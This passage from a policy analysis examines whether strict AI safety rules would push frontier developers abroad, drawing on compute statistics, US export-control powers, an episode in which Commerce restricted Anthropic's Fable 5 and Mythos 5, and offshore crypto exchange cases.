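The futility argument also assumes that foreign developers will publish every model as soon as it is ready. Z.ai, however, briefly held back the weights of GLM-5.3. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), the company had trained the model specifically to find vulnerabilities and at first gave access only to selected security partners.

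According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.ai published the weights after two weeks of safety evaluation, under the MIT licence, which imposes almost no conditions. Anthropic's partners had months, a much longer period, but no foreign government had required Z.ai to wait.

The Chinese government has more power over these releases than any foreign regulator, since the developers, their staff and their servers are mostly in China. But it did not write its rules with safety abroad in mind. Its 2023 measures on generative AI require a security assessment for services that could influence public opinion, but only if those services are offered to the public in mainland China. The measures do not cover a developer that only publishes weights for foreigners.

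On 16 October 2026 China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, which would cover deploying restricted models overseas but not access through an online interface, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Six days later, an account linked to the state broadcaster said that DeepSeek and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, had completed a registration process for releasing models openly and licensing them abroad (*China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026)). The account also said that companies could continue business as usual (Stan, *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (2026)).

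So far the controls look more like a way to keep track of technology than a test of safety. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro less than three weeks after the proposal. In July, Uren had predicted that releases of powerful open models would soon stop, partly because Beijing would grow uncomfortable with tools that anyone could use for hacking, but they have continued. The Chinese government also has reasons to keep them going. Its State Council has called for an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence", and free models attract users abroad.

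If Beijing started refusing permission to publish model weights, Chinese companies could still sell access to the models over the internet. Foreign governments could at least block these hosted services.

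## What keeps frontier developers in place

Chinese companies publish the best open-weight models, but a handful of American companies still build the strongest models overall. Most of what these American companies need is in the United States, and the federal government has several ways to stop them from taking it abroad. If they could easily move, a strict federal requirement would bind only the ones that chose to stay.

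### Computing power, capital and researchers

Computing power is the strongest force keeping frontier developers where they are. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, about 72% of the AI computing power acquired worldwide since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, leaving roughly 18% for everywhere else. The American share is still growing and reached 78% of new computing power in the first half of 2026, Yam News reported, citing the same research.

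Epoch AI's *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, November 2026) compared Huawei's campus at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, with the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Cottier and Bye used satellite images of the cooling equipment to estimate how much power the buildings could use, and Huawei's sales figures to estimate which chips were inside. They estimated that about 113,000 Huawei chips were in operation, equivalent to 81,000 of Nvidia's H100s. Colossus 2 has about 14 times as much computing power. The estimate is rough, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000 H100 equivalents, but even at the top of that range Horinger would have only about an eighth of Colossus 2's capacity. Cottier and Bye found only two other Chinese sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger.

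Horinger is still big enough to train a model that reaches the compute threshold in California's safety law, 10^26 FLOP. At the 40% of peak speed assumed earlier, 81,000 H100s would get there in about five weeks.

Buildings and electricity are spread more evenly than chips. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, put data-centre capacity at the end of 2026 at 56 gigawatts in the United States, over 24 in China and about 31 elsewhere. The United States therefore has about half the world's data-centre capacity but nearly three-quarters of its AI computing power. Better chips probably explain much of the difference. Huawei is on course to produce roughly 25 times less computing power than Nvidia, according to Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*

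Capital is concentrated too. Private investment in AI was $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, according to daily.dev's summary of Stanford's 2026 AI Index. Those figures exclude state money, which matters more in China.

Researchers are the easiest of these to move, and they already work in many countries. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) ranks China first in AI publications and citations, and Switzerland and Singapore highest in AI researchers per head. MUFG's *The AI Weekly* (2026) reproduces a ranking from The Economist that puts the United States and China well ahead of other countries, based on the workplaces of first authors at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The number of AI researchers moving to the United States has fallen by 89% since 2017, with much of the drop in the latest year, according to the daily.dev summary. American labs therefore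 have fewer newcomers to hire, though this doesn't mean that the researchers already there are leaving.

### Customers, cloud partners and contracts

A developer that moved its headquarters abroad would still have to meet American conditions for market access unless it also gave up its American customers. If half of a developer's profit came from the United States, for example, it would lose less by delaying each yearly release worldwide by almost six months than by leaving the American market.

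Most labs also depend on American cloud companies. OpenAI reportedly rents most of its computing power on long-term contracts, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. Epoch AI calculated that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google and Meta are also frontier developers, and they would have to move or abandon large businesses besides AI if they relocated.

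Government contracts give developers a weaker reason to stay. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each, much less than they earn from other customers. Losing the government's goodwill can cost a developer more than losing the contract. In February 2026, during a dispute over how the military could use Anthropic's models, the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, which can also discourage other firms that do business with the military from dealing with it.

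### The argument that an American lab could not leave

*Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US*, by the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, makes the fullest case that these ties would hold. It considers a company that leaves to escape the US government's control. Moving its headquarters abroad would not be enough, because Washington could still give orders to the company's American banks and cloud suppliers. The company would also have to move its chips, staff, money and model weights.

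| What the company needs | How Washington could block it | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Its existing chips | Require an export licence, even if the company is moving its own property | Chips already in foreign data centres |
| New chips | Threaten manufacturers' access to American technology | Suppliers that don't need it, such as Huawei |
| Money | Freeze assets and block payments under emergency powers | Employees' private savings |
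| Model weights | Require a licence, or block the transfer | An exemption for information; weights already published |
| Staff | Restrict foreign employees' access; prosecute managers | People can resign and emigrate |

A frontier developer could not relocate secretly. Redwood Research points out that smugglers usually move a few thousand chips at a time, whereas a frontier developer would have to move millions. Hundreds or thousands of employees would also have to know about the plan.

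The emergency powers come from the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977. A president who declares an emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" from abroad can freeze property and block transactions in which a foreigner has an interest. Almost any relocation would involve such transactions, since even renting a foreign office could count. The president does not need a vote in Congress, and anyone who deliberately breaks the resulting rules can go to prison.

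The company could argue that an American firm's decision to leave is not a foreign threat. Redwood Research expects the definition of a foreign threat to cover the loss of American control over frontier AI, because past interpretations have been broad. In February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that IEEPA does not authorise tariffs, but Redwood Research distinguishes tariffs, which are a tax, from an outright ban, which the statute plainly allows.

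IEEPA's exemption for "informational materials" is a more serious limit. It was part of the reason federal judges blocked President Trump's attempt to use the law against TikTok in 2020. A company could make the same argument about its model weights, but not about its bank accounts or chips, so it might win the right to move the weights and still have no chips to run them on.

Redwood Research's next premise is that a company that left without its American assets would fall behind. The figures on computing power support this. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI together used 20% to 30% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, or 7% to 10% each on average. Only about 18% is outside the United States and China, so a departing lab would need between a third and a little over half of that to match its current share. Much of it is already used by other companies or owned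 by American firms.

A lab that falls behind after moving abroad could still build models dangerous enough to worry the country it left. Chinese developers have far less computing power than American ones, yet their models trail by only months, and a relocated lab with experienced staff might do about as well.

The argument also depends on political will. Redwood Research cites the White House's July 2025 AI Action Plan, which treats American dominance in AI as a matter of national security, and bipartisan support for keeping AI technology at home. It compares a frontier lab's departure to the arms maker Lockheed Martin moving to Canada. This premise could change fastest, because it depends on who is president. But an administration that sympathised with the company could repeal the requirement the company was fleeing, which would also keep it in the country.

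The federal government would not stop a lab from moving from San Francisco to Texas, so Redwood Research's argument gives little support to state requirements. Those requirements have to reach developers through sales or other conduct connected with the state.

### The order against Fable and Mythos

No frontier lab has tried to leave, but in June 2026 the US government showed that it could restrict one quickly. Anthropic had released two versions of the same model on 9 June. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of partners for defending software against attack.

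Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies its computing power, found a way around Fable's safeguards. According to Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, called the result a working cyber weapon and said Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic disagreed in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), saying that the technique had revealed a few minor flaws that were already known and that other public models could find.

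On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring a licence before any foreign national could use either model, even inside the United States. The requirement covered Anthropic's own staff on temporary visas but not permanent residents. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone within hours.

The two sides then negotiated for over two weeks. Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks risky requests. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the classifier stopped Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but also blocked more harmless coding requests. Anthropic also tested eight other models, including its small Haiku 4.5, and found that all of them could produce the one working attack in Amazon's report.

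On 26 June Lutnick let certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5 again but kept the restriction on Fable, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). His letter of 30 June, quoted in Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), ended the licence requirement for both models, and Fable was back the next day. According to Fortune (2026), Lutnick wrote on X that the government had been working with Anthropic to ensure the model's "alignment" with American interests.

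Anthropic promised the government earlier access to its most capable new models and their safeguards, quick warnings about serious failures, and computing power for testing and research. For eighteen days it had been unable to sell until officials were satisfied, much like a developer under an affirmative safety requirement, except that nobody had published a standard for it to meet.

The episode supports Redwood Research's view that the executive has the tools and the will to act fast. It is weaker evidence about an actual departure, because Anthropic wanted to stay in business in the United States and so had a strong reason to settle. The government also wanted a quick resolution. Rozenshtein notes that a long ban could have shaken confidence in the American AI industry.

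### Whether remote use is an export

Most export controls are public rules about a type of product or a named buyer. Lutnick instead used an "is-informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it now needs a licence for particular transactions. The letter takes effect immediately, without the public consultation that a normal rule requires. The Commerce Department sends such letters fairly regularly to stop chip companies from supplying particular Chinese customers, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. The department had never before used export controls to cut off access to an AI model.

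Lutnick cited a power to impose interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security, and another that applies when an item might reach military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. The second is an odd basis for cutting off civilians in Canada. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, arguing among other things that the order exceeded the department's authority.

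A more basic dispute is whether Anthropic had exported anything. Users abroad send Fable prompts and receive answers, while the weights stay on the company's servers. Export law also covers "deemed exports", which are releases of controlled technology to foreigners inside the United States. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* questions whether answering a prompt counts as a release, because the user never sees the weights or the source code.

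The department's past opinions support that view. According to Mayer Brown, it said in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely was not an export if no technology or source code changed hands. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give the department power over remote access. This suggests that the department does not already have that power.

The government's best reply is that a foreign lab could obtain the technology by distilling the model's answers. Harvard Law Review counters by analogy that the deemed-export rule excludes finished software, even though programmers can sometimes reconstruct source code from it. Rozenshtein suggests that the government could instead treat a dangerous answer as controlled technology in its own right if someone needs it to build a cyber weapon. That would justify blocking certain answers more easily than blocking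 every foreign user, unless the company's filters were unreliable.

This dispute would be little help to a lab that wanted to leave, because copying weights to a server in Vienna is much more clearly an export than answering a question from Vienna. The government no longer has a standing licence rule for weights, but it could send another letter. The lab could avoid export controls by publishing its weights, since the rules exempt widely available software, but then its competitors would have the weights too.

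### Gradual moves and friendly hosts

A lab might avoid a confrontation by moving abroad gradually, opening an office one year and a large data centre the next. Redwood Research expects this to cause a substantial backlash too. That is its least convincing premise, since the US government has approved advanced chips for data centres in the Gulf and made it easier for American companies to use chips in Southeast Asia. A company could move much of its training abroad under policies like these without alarming anyone.

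A developer that moved its computing abroad would not gain much independence. Its chips would still be subject to American export law, and an American cloud company would often own the data centre. The rising American share of new computing power also suggests that no large outflow has begun.

European politicians have tried to attract Anthropic. Earlier in 2026, after Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, the German Social Democrat Matthias Mieves proposed offering the company a base in Berlin, Paris or Munich and assembling European investors for it, DW reported. In late June, while Fable was still offline, Austria's state secretary for digitalisation, Alexander Pröll, asked the European Commission to explore bringing the company to the EU. He offered legal certainty, market access and capital, according to Reuters' *Austria urges Europe to host Anthropic following US curbs on AI access*.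 He did not explain how the move would work and acknowledged that people would doubt it was possible. There is no public sign that Anthropic took up either idea.

Europe could offer customers and predictable law, but not enough computing power. All of its major publicly reported AI data centres together appear to have less than the single site that Amazon built for Anthropic in Indiana, according to *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, 2026). *You Can’t Regulate Your Way to AI Sovereignty* (Toma, 2026) adds that a company in Europe would still depend on American chips and clouds, and that Washington would need to cut off only one of them. Europe has some leverage because the Dutch company ASML makes machines that every advanced chip factory needs, but using it could start a trade war, a risk a government would take only if it wanted an AI lab very badly.

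The United Arab Emirates can build faster than Europe, but it too needs American permission for its chips. China is the only large host with its own chip industry, but it is also the destination Washington would try hardest to block. Redwood Research thinks the United States would probably stop a move even to an ally. It points out that Washington made European companies comply with its Iran policy by threatening sanctions.

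### Earlier threats to leave

In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in London that the company would try to comply with the EU's draft AI Act but would stop operating in Europe if it could not. Two days later he wrote that it had no plans to leave. OpenAI opened an office in Dublin that year and later signed the EU's code of practice. Altman had threatened to leave the European market, not to move the company. The threat may have helped OpenAI, which had lobbied against treating general-purpose models as high-risk by default. The final Act did not treat them that way.

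California's SB 1047 came closer to requiring proof of safety, since it would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm. In August 2024 OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, warned in a letter that the bill could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California. Bloomberg reported that OpenAI had paused talks about expanding its San Francisco offices. The bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, replied that companies could not avoid the bill by moving, because it covered any company doing business in California. The governor vetoed the bill in September, so OpenAI's warning was never tested.

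The governor signed SB 53 a year later. That same month, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI executives had discussed leaving California if the state obstructed the company's conversion to a for-profit structure. OpenAI denied planning to leave. In October the state's attorney general allowed the conversion and announced that OpenAI had committed to staying. No frontier developer is publicly known to have left the state because of SB 53, but the law mainly requires disclosure, which gives developers little reason to move.

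In these cases the companies stayed, but they got some of what they wanted. A threat to leave can work even if the company would never carry it out, as long as legislators can't be sure of that. Redwood Research concludes that labs can no longer gain leverage over the federal government by threatening to relocate. A state governor has more reason to worry, because Elon Musk moved Tesla's headquarters from California to Texas in 2021.

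### Shifts without a move

Development can also move abroad without any company leaving, if investors and founders start their next projects elsewhere. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy modelled the finances of data centres in different countries and found that how soon a centre could open mattered most. Opening a year late would cost a 100-megawatt American data centre more than $500 million over its life, a greater loss than if its electricity price doubled. The United States and the United Arab Emirates top their ranking, but a one-year delay would drop the United States to fifth, behind the Emirates, Finland, Canada and India.

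A safety requirement would have that effect only if it kept data centres idle. A rule that delayed the release of one model would not idle them, because its developer could use the same chips to run older models or train the next one. A rule requiring approval before each large training run would be more likely to, particularly at sites built for a single developer.

New companies have few of the ties that keep established developers in place. Former researchers from Meta and Google DeepMind founded Mistral in Paris in 2023, and Yann LeCun, Meta's longtime chief AI scientist, chose the same city for his start-up after leaving the company. Founders often choose a location mainly for reasons unrelated to safety law. American policy may also be pushing people away, since the June order briefly stopped Anthropic's foreign researchers from using the models they had helped to build. Rozenshtein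 warns that lasting restrictions of this kind would make it very hard for American labs to recruit abroad.

Foreign governments also reacted to the order. *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026) described a rush towards "sovereign" AI, meaning systems that another country's government cannot switch off. CEPA, a Washington think tank, thought the order had angered Europeans while Chinese competitors gained ground. If customers come to see American models as unreliable, the labs can lose foreign revenue even if they stay in the United States.

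Chinese developers are the most immediate alternative. By July, Z.ai had reportedly finished a one-gigawatt data centre that uses only Chinese chips and had switched on part of it (James, 2026, *Z.ai powers up a 1-gigawatt AI data center*). That part is probably small, since Cottier and Bye's search found few sites as large as Horinger. But the daily.dev summary puts the performance gap between the best American and Chinese models at only 2.7%, although the United States has acquired about seven times as much computing power as China. A federal requirement that held American labs back for a year could therefore put a Chinese developer in the lead. That would be less likely if, as the House committees believe, much of China's progress comes from copying American models.

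## What happened when crypto companies moved offshore

People who expect AI companies to escape strict rules often point to cryptocurrency exchanges. Several of the largest registered in lenient countries while earning much of their money in strict ones. In *Offshore*, Nussbaum (2023) predicts that AI companies will do the same. He imagines a firm that sells election propaganda written by a model with no safeguards. A holding company in Bermuda runs an algorithm licensed from Ireland in a Brazilian data centre and sends the profits to Guernsey, so each country's regulator oversees only part of the business.

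The American rules these exchanges avoided mainly required them to register, identify customers and report suspicious transactions. None of the rules required an exchange to prove that it was safe.

An offshore exchange needed little more than a company in a lenient country, some rented servers and a website. Customers could send it cryptocurrency directly, and much of its business therefore never passed through a bank. The exchange would announce that it did not serve Americans but make the ban easy to get around. BitMEX asked new customers only for an email address. According to the law firm Pillsbury, BitMEX's only geographical barrier was a check on the user's IP address, which a virtual private network can disguise.

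### BitMEX

Arthur Hayes, Benjamin Delo and Samuel Reed founded BitMEX in about 2014 to sell derivatives, which are bets on future prices, and registered it in the Seychelles. Hayes boasted that bribing officials there cost just "a coconut", according to the indictment described in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Founders And Executives Of Off-Shore Cryptocurrency Derivatives Exchange Charged With Violation*. Much of BitMEX's trading and profit still came from American customers, according to a complaint by the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US derivatives regulator, quoted in Money Laundering Watch's *Incorporating in the Seychelles but Allegedly Operating in the U.S. Spells Trouble* (2020).

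BitMEX claimed to have left the American market in September 2015. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Founders Of Cryptocurrency Exchange Plead Guilty To Bank Secrecy Act Violations* calls the withdrawal a sham and reports that the exchange had thousands of American customers. Co-founder Benjamin Delo let one of them keep trading because he was "famous in Bitcoin", and changed the country in the customer's file. BitMEX filed no suspicious activity reports between 2014 and September 2020.

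In October 2020 prosecutors charged the founders and their first employee, Gregory Dwyer, with conspiracy and with violating the Bank Secrecy Act, the main American law against money laundering. BitMEX's companies agreed in August 2021 to pay a $100 million civil penalty, according to Baker McKenzie (2025). The founders pleaded guilty in 2022 and paid $10 million each, but none went to prison. BitMEX pleaded guilty in July 2024, and in January 2025 a judge fined it another $100 million.

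Ten weeks later, on 27 March, President Trump pardoned the founders (Lowenstein Sandler, 2025). He also pardoned Dwyer and the company, according to Reuters' *Trump pardons BitMEX co-founders, White House official says*. A presidential pardon covers federal crimes, so these pardons did not cancel the civil penalty.

### Binance

Binance opened in 2017 and quickly became the world's largest exchange, with more customers in the United States than in any other country. In 2019 it said it would block Americans and opened a separate exchange for them, Binance.US. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Binance and CEO Plead Guilty to Federal Charges in $4B Resolution* explains how Binance kept its most valuable American customers anyway. Executives, including the founder, Changpeng Zhao, planned to help big traders open new accounts in the names of offshore companies. Employees phoned American clients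 and encouraged them to supply information suggesting they were outside the country.

On 21 November 2023 Binance pleaded guilty to conspiring to violate the Bank Secrecy Act, failing to register as a money transmitter, and breaking sanctions law. It agreed to forfeit $2.51 billion, pay a fine of $1.81 billion, and accept an independent monitor for three years. The two payments total about $4.3 billion, or about 2.7 times the $1.6 billion in profit it had made from American users. Zhao pleaded guilty to failing to maintain an effective anti-money-laundering programme, resigned as chief executive, and served four months in prison.

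Trump pardoned Zhao in October 2025. The White House said the previous administration had prosecuted him in its "war on cryptocurrency" (Weiss, *Trump pardons Binance founder Changpeng Zhao*, 2025). Critics noted that Binance had business ties to the Trump family. Bloomberg reported that Binance had helped one of the family's ventures launch a stablecoin, a token meant to keep a fixed value, usually one dollar (*Binance Founder Zhao Wins Trump Pardon in Latest Clemency*, 2025).

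Zhao now lives in Abu Dhabi and is still Binance's majority shareholder, with a fortune estimated at $114 billion, according to FintecDaily's *探访加密货币大佬赵长鹏* (2026). Operating offshore was clearly profitable for him. Binance's compliance is still in dispute. A group of Democratic senators has asked the Treasury and Justice Departments how they are overseeing the exchange, after reports that it had facilitated Iranian sanctions evasion, according to Law360's *Dems Press Treasury, DOJ On Binance Sanctions Compliance*.

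### FTX

FTX, which Sam Bankman-Fried founded in 2019, moved its headquarters from Hong Kong to the Bahamas in 2021, soon after the country passed a law to attract crypto businesses. The company told customers that it kept their deposits separate from its own money. But Bankman-Fried had FTX's software altered so that Alameda Research, his trading firm, could withdraw almost unlimited amounts.

FTX collapsed in November 2022. Customers lost about $8 billion, investors $1.7 billion and lenders $1.3 billion, according to Neumeister (2026), in *Appeals court upholds FTX co-founder Sam Bankman-Fried's fraud conviction*. The estate has since repaid most customers the dollar value of their accounts on the day FTX filed for bankruptcy, though many of their tokens later rose a great deal in price.

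The Bahamas arrested Bankman-Fried that December at the request of the United States and extradited him the same month, Fortune (2024) reported. A jury convicted him on seven counts of fraud, conspiracy and money laundering. A judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison and ordered him to forfeit $11 billion, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Samuel Bankman-Fried Sentenced to 25 Years*. An appeals court upheld the conviction in June 2026, the week he applied for a pardon (ABC News, *Sam Bankman-Fried loses appeal of fraud conviction in FTX case*, 2026).

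FTX is the weakest of the three as an example of regulatory arbitrage, because stealing deposits is a crime in the Bahamas too. But where a customer lived still mattered. Japan required exchanges to hold customers' assets separately, and FTX's Japanese customers could withdraw their money again in February 2023, long before most others got any back.

### How the United States reached them

The United States had a legal claim over offshore exchanges that served American customers, because those exchanges had to register in the United States even if they were based elsewhere. European regulators had a similar claim against Clearview AI but had collected nothing from it by late 2025. American prosecutors, however, also had practical ways to make offshore companies obey.

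Offshore exchanges still depended on the dollar. An exchange can run on cryptocurrency alone for a while, but eventually it needs banks to pay staff, buy property or let customers cash out. BitMEX lied to a bank about what one of its subsidiaries did to move millions of dollars through the American financial system, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Global Cryptocurrency Exchange BitMEX Fined $100 Million For Violating Bank Secrecy Act*. Bankman-Fried also lied to banks about customers' deposits.

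Prosecutors also charged individuals. They arrested Reed in Massachusetts, where he lived, and Hayes and Delo surrendered the following year. The United States was able to extradite Bankman-Fried because the Bahamas cooperated. Zhao was based in the United Arab Emirates, which has no extradition treaty with the United States, yet he flew to Seattle to plead guilty. He and his company evidently preferred settling to spending years cut off from American banks and unable to travel safely.

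All this took years:

| Company | Conduct began | Criminal charges or plea | Harm or violations in the meantime |
|---|---|---|---|
| BitMEX | By September 2015 | October 2020 | Thousands of American customers and no reports of suspicious activity |
| Binance | 2017 | November 2023 | More than $898 million in trades between American users and people in Iran |
| FTX | 2019 | December 2022 | More than $11 billion in losses |

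Binance also handled the proceeds of ransomware, which harmed people who had never used an exchange.

### Where the business went

The cases show that companies could serve strict countries from lenient ones, but they don't show how much activity moved because of regulation. Sharma, Bhatt and Giri (2026), in *Regulatory Migration to Europe*, studied initial coin offerings, in which start-ups raise money by selling new tokens. In July 2017 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) warned that many of these tokens could be securities, which companies must normally register before selling. Using data from 2014 to 2021, Sharma and colleagues estimate that Europe gained about 14 offerings a month relative to other regions after the warning.

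That figure overstates the shift. Europe averaged 2.6 offerings a month before the warning and 18.7 afterwards, but offerings were increasing rapidly everywhere. If Europe had grown only as fast as the rest of the world, it would have reached about 14.1 a month. Only about 4.6 of the extra monthly offerings reflect faster growth in Europe, whose share of the world total rose from 43% to 50%. The increase is still significant in tests based on proportional growth. However, Sharma and colleagues found no relative fall in North America, so Europe's gain may have come from new projects choosing Europe rather than American ones leaving. They also caution that their data often record where a project was registered, not where people worked, and that other events could explain the timing.

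*Ban, Boom, and Echo!*, an earlier study of 108 countries by Bellavitis, Cumming and Vanacker, examined how one country's ban affects token offerings elsewhere. Sharma and colleagues summarise its result as a short-run rise in offerings in other countries, followed by a longer adjustment.

Figures on developers come mostly from Electric Capital, a venture firm that invests in crypto. North America's share of crypto developers fell from 45% in 2015 to about 27% in 2022 and 23% in 2024, according to Squiffs, in *Developers Are Leaving the United States and Europe for Asia*. The falling share doesn't show that developers left, as the title claims, because it could also result from faster growth in other regions. The share also fell about as fast before American regulators stepped up enforcement in 2023 as it did afterward. Electric Capital's *Asia Leads in Crypto Developers While the U.S. Continues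 to Lose Ground* uses self-reported locations, available for only about 110,000 of 366,000 developers.

The clearest move involved the specialised computers that Bitcoin "miners" run to process transactions in return for new coins. China had as much as 70.9% of the world's mining power until it banned mining in 2021, according to *SoK* (2022), a survey of research on blockchain decentralisation. Total mining power fell by about 65% in one month. It recovered within about half a year as miners shipped machines abroad or bought new ones, and by 2022 the United States had more than a third of it. But this was a complete ban, so miners could not stay and comply.

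### MiCA and the American turn

The EU's Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation (MiCA) is closer to an affirmative safety requirement than the American rules were, because a company must satisfy a regulator before it may offer crypto services or issue a stablecoin in the EU. The stablecoin rules applied from June 2024 and the rest from that December, though existing firms could have until July 2026 to get a licence.

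Tether, which issues the largest stablecoin, USDT, did not apply for authorisation. Its competitor Circle obtained authorisation for USDC, the second largest. Several exchanges stopped offering USDT to Europeans by the end of March 2025. *Does Regulation Bite at Gateways?* (Borri and Shakhnov, 2026) compared trading on 14 exchanges in the 15 days before and after. USDC's share of all trading in the two coins rose only slightly, from 17.7% to 18.2%. But on the four exchanges with a large European audience, USDT trading fell by about 20% relative to the other ten. USDC trading on those four did not grow significantly, while USDT trading grew on the global exchanges.

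Borri and Shakhnov conclude that the rule shifted trading between exchanges without changing the total much. They observed exchanges, not customers, so they can't tell whether Europeans took their business abroad. The EU may have achieved its aim in its own market even though USDT trading continued worldwide.

Other companies decided that the EU market was worth getting a licence for. In 2025, two exchanges that had grown offshore obtained licences, OKX in Malta and Bybit in Austria. Because a licence from one member state is valid in all of them, companies could still choose among the EU's national regulators. In July 2025 the EU's securities regulator criticised Malta for licensing one company before resolving some important questions about it.

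American policy changed at the same time. In 2025 the SEC dropped its lawsuit against Binance, and Congress passed the GENIUS Act, which gave stablecoins a federal legal framework. OKX returned to the American market that April, two months after pleading guilty to operating there without a licence and agreeing to pay more than $500 million. Tether announced a separate stablecoin for Americans instead of changing USDT for everyone. Companies that had waited abroad for a friendlier American government now had one, but it is too early to say whether developers have moved back too.

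### How far the comparison goes

| Feature | Offshore crypto exchange | Frontier AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| Capital | Binance raised about $15 million in 2017 to get started | About $1.5 billion for the chips alone |
| Scarce hardware | None; ordinary servers are enough | Tens of thousands of advanced chips |
| Team | A few dozen people | Hundreds or thousands |
| Visibility | Public website, but hidden customers and accounts | Conspicuous data centres, but hidden internal models |
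| Customers | Traders who can move their money in minutes | Often businesses with contracts and local offices |
| Who suffers the harm | Mainly customers, investors and lenders | Possibly people who have never used the model |

The chip figure assumes 50,000 H100s at $30,000 each, enough to reach California's compute threshold in about two months. A company that needs this much hardware cannot relocate just by registering in the Seychelles, and American labs have other ties that keep them where they are. Nussbaum concedes that, when he wrote, the most effective systems were large and expensive and belonged to firms with much to lose.

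Bitcoin mining, like AI training, needs hardware, but each mining machine works almost independently and requires only electricity and a modest internet connection, so miners can spread their machines across several countries. The chips in a frontier training run have to exchange data constantly over very fast links, so a developer normally needs them at one site or a few closely connected ones. Running a finished open-weight model is much more like mining, since many operators can do it separately.

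American customers and banks would give the United States similar leverage over an offshore AI company that sold to businesses, but much less over one that gave its model away.

The years of delay would also matter more for AI. In October 2026, Binance reported a possible hack and put the total impact at about $6.3 billion, according to PBS News' *Binance flags 'potential security issue,' says approximately $6.3 billion impacted* (2026). Financial losses can be counted and sometimes repaid, as they were to FTX's customers, but prosecuting a developer five years after somebody used its model to start an epidemic would compensate hardly anyone.

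The analogy holds best for small teams that modify and share open-weight models. Nussbaum expected models to become smaller and spread to less constrained organisations, and many now run on a single machine. Tornado Cash, a program that hides where cryptocurrency came from, is a close parallel. Its creators published code on a blockchain that nobody, including them, could alter or switch off. The US Treasury sanctioned it in 2022, partly because North Korean hackers had used it. In November 2024 a federal appeals court ruled that the Treasury could not block this unchangeable code under the emergency-powers law, because nobody could own or control it and so it was not property. The Treasury lifted the sanctions four months later. A developer that has published a model's weights could make a similar argument about the copies, though it could still face charges for its own conduct.

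## Whether strict rules at home move development abroad

Offshore crypto exchanges mostly harmed the people who dealt with them. But opponents of AI safety rules argue that a strict rule at home leaves everybody less safe, because the development it discourages continues elsewhere with less care.

### The displacement argument

The argument has five steps:

1. The rule costs developers a lot of money or time.
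2. The cost moves development out of the country or slows it down there.
3. Development elsewhere replaces what the country lost.
4. Developers elsewhere are less careful.
5. Total risk therefore rises.

The last step does not necessarily follow from the other four. A rule can drive some work to places with weak safeguards and still lower total risk if it makes the work that stays much safer.

In United Nations University's *The AI Governance Arbitrage*, Tshilidzi Marwala warns that developers who find safety audits too burdensome might move to laxer jurisdictions. He names no AI developer that has done so. In its letter against California's SB 1047, OpenAI (2024) quoted Representative Zoe Lofgren's similar warning that companies might incorporate elsewhere or not release models in the state.

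American officials usually argue that strict rules would let China overtake the United States, rather than that developers would move abroad. TheWrap's *Trump Signs AI Executive Order to Preempt State-Level Protections* quotes the December 2025 order as saying that, to win, American companies "must be free to innovate without cumbersome regulation". David Sacks warned in June 2026 that overregulation could erase a US lead of only six to nine months, according to Moriarty (2026), in *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *Trump’s AI stance is politically toxic*, quote a September post in which President Trump wrote that only China was happy about opposition to AI.

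OpenAI has used the phrase "regulatory arbitrage" more narrowly, to describe unequal enforcement. In a March 2025 submission to the White House, the company's head of global affairs wrote that China benefits from American state laws because states can enforce them more easily against American companies than against Chinese ones (Lehane, 2025). The European regulators' experience with DeepSeek and Clearview gives this complaint some support.

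The argument is strongest when the leading developer is also the most careful. If a rule slows this developer down, a rival that skips the safety tests reaches a dangerous capability first. Fudan University describes Anthropic as reasoning similarly that a laboratory that paused alone would fall behind its competitors without achieving its safety aims. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applies the same logic to all the leading American labs, any of which would fall behind the others if it slowed down alone.

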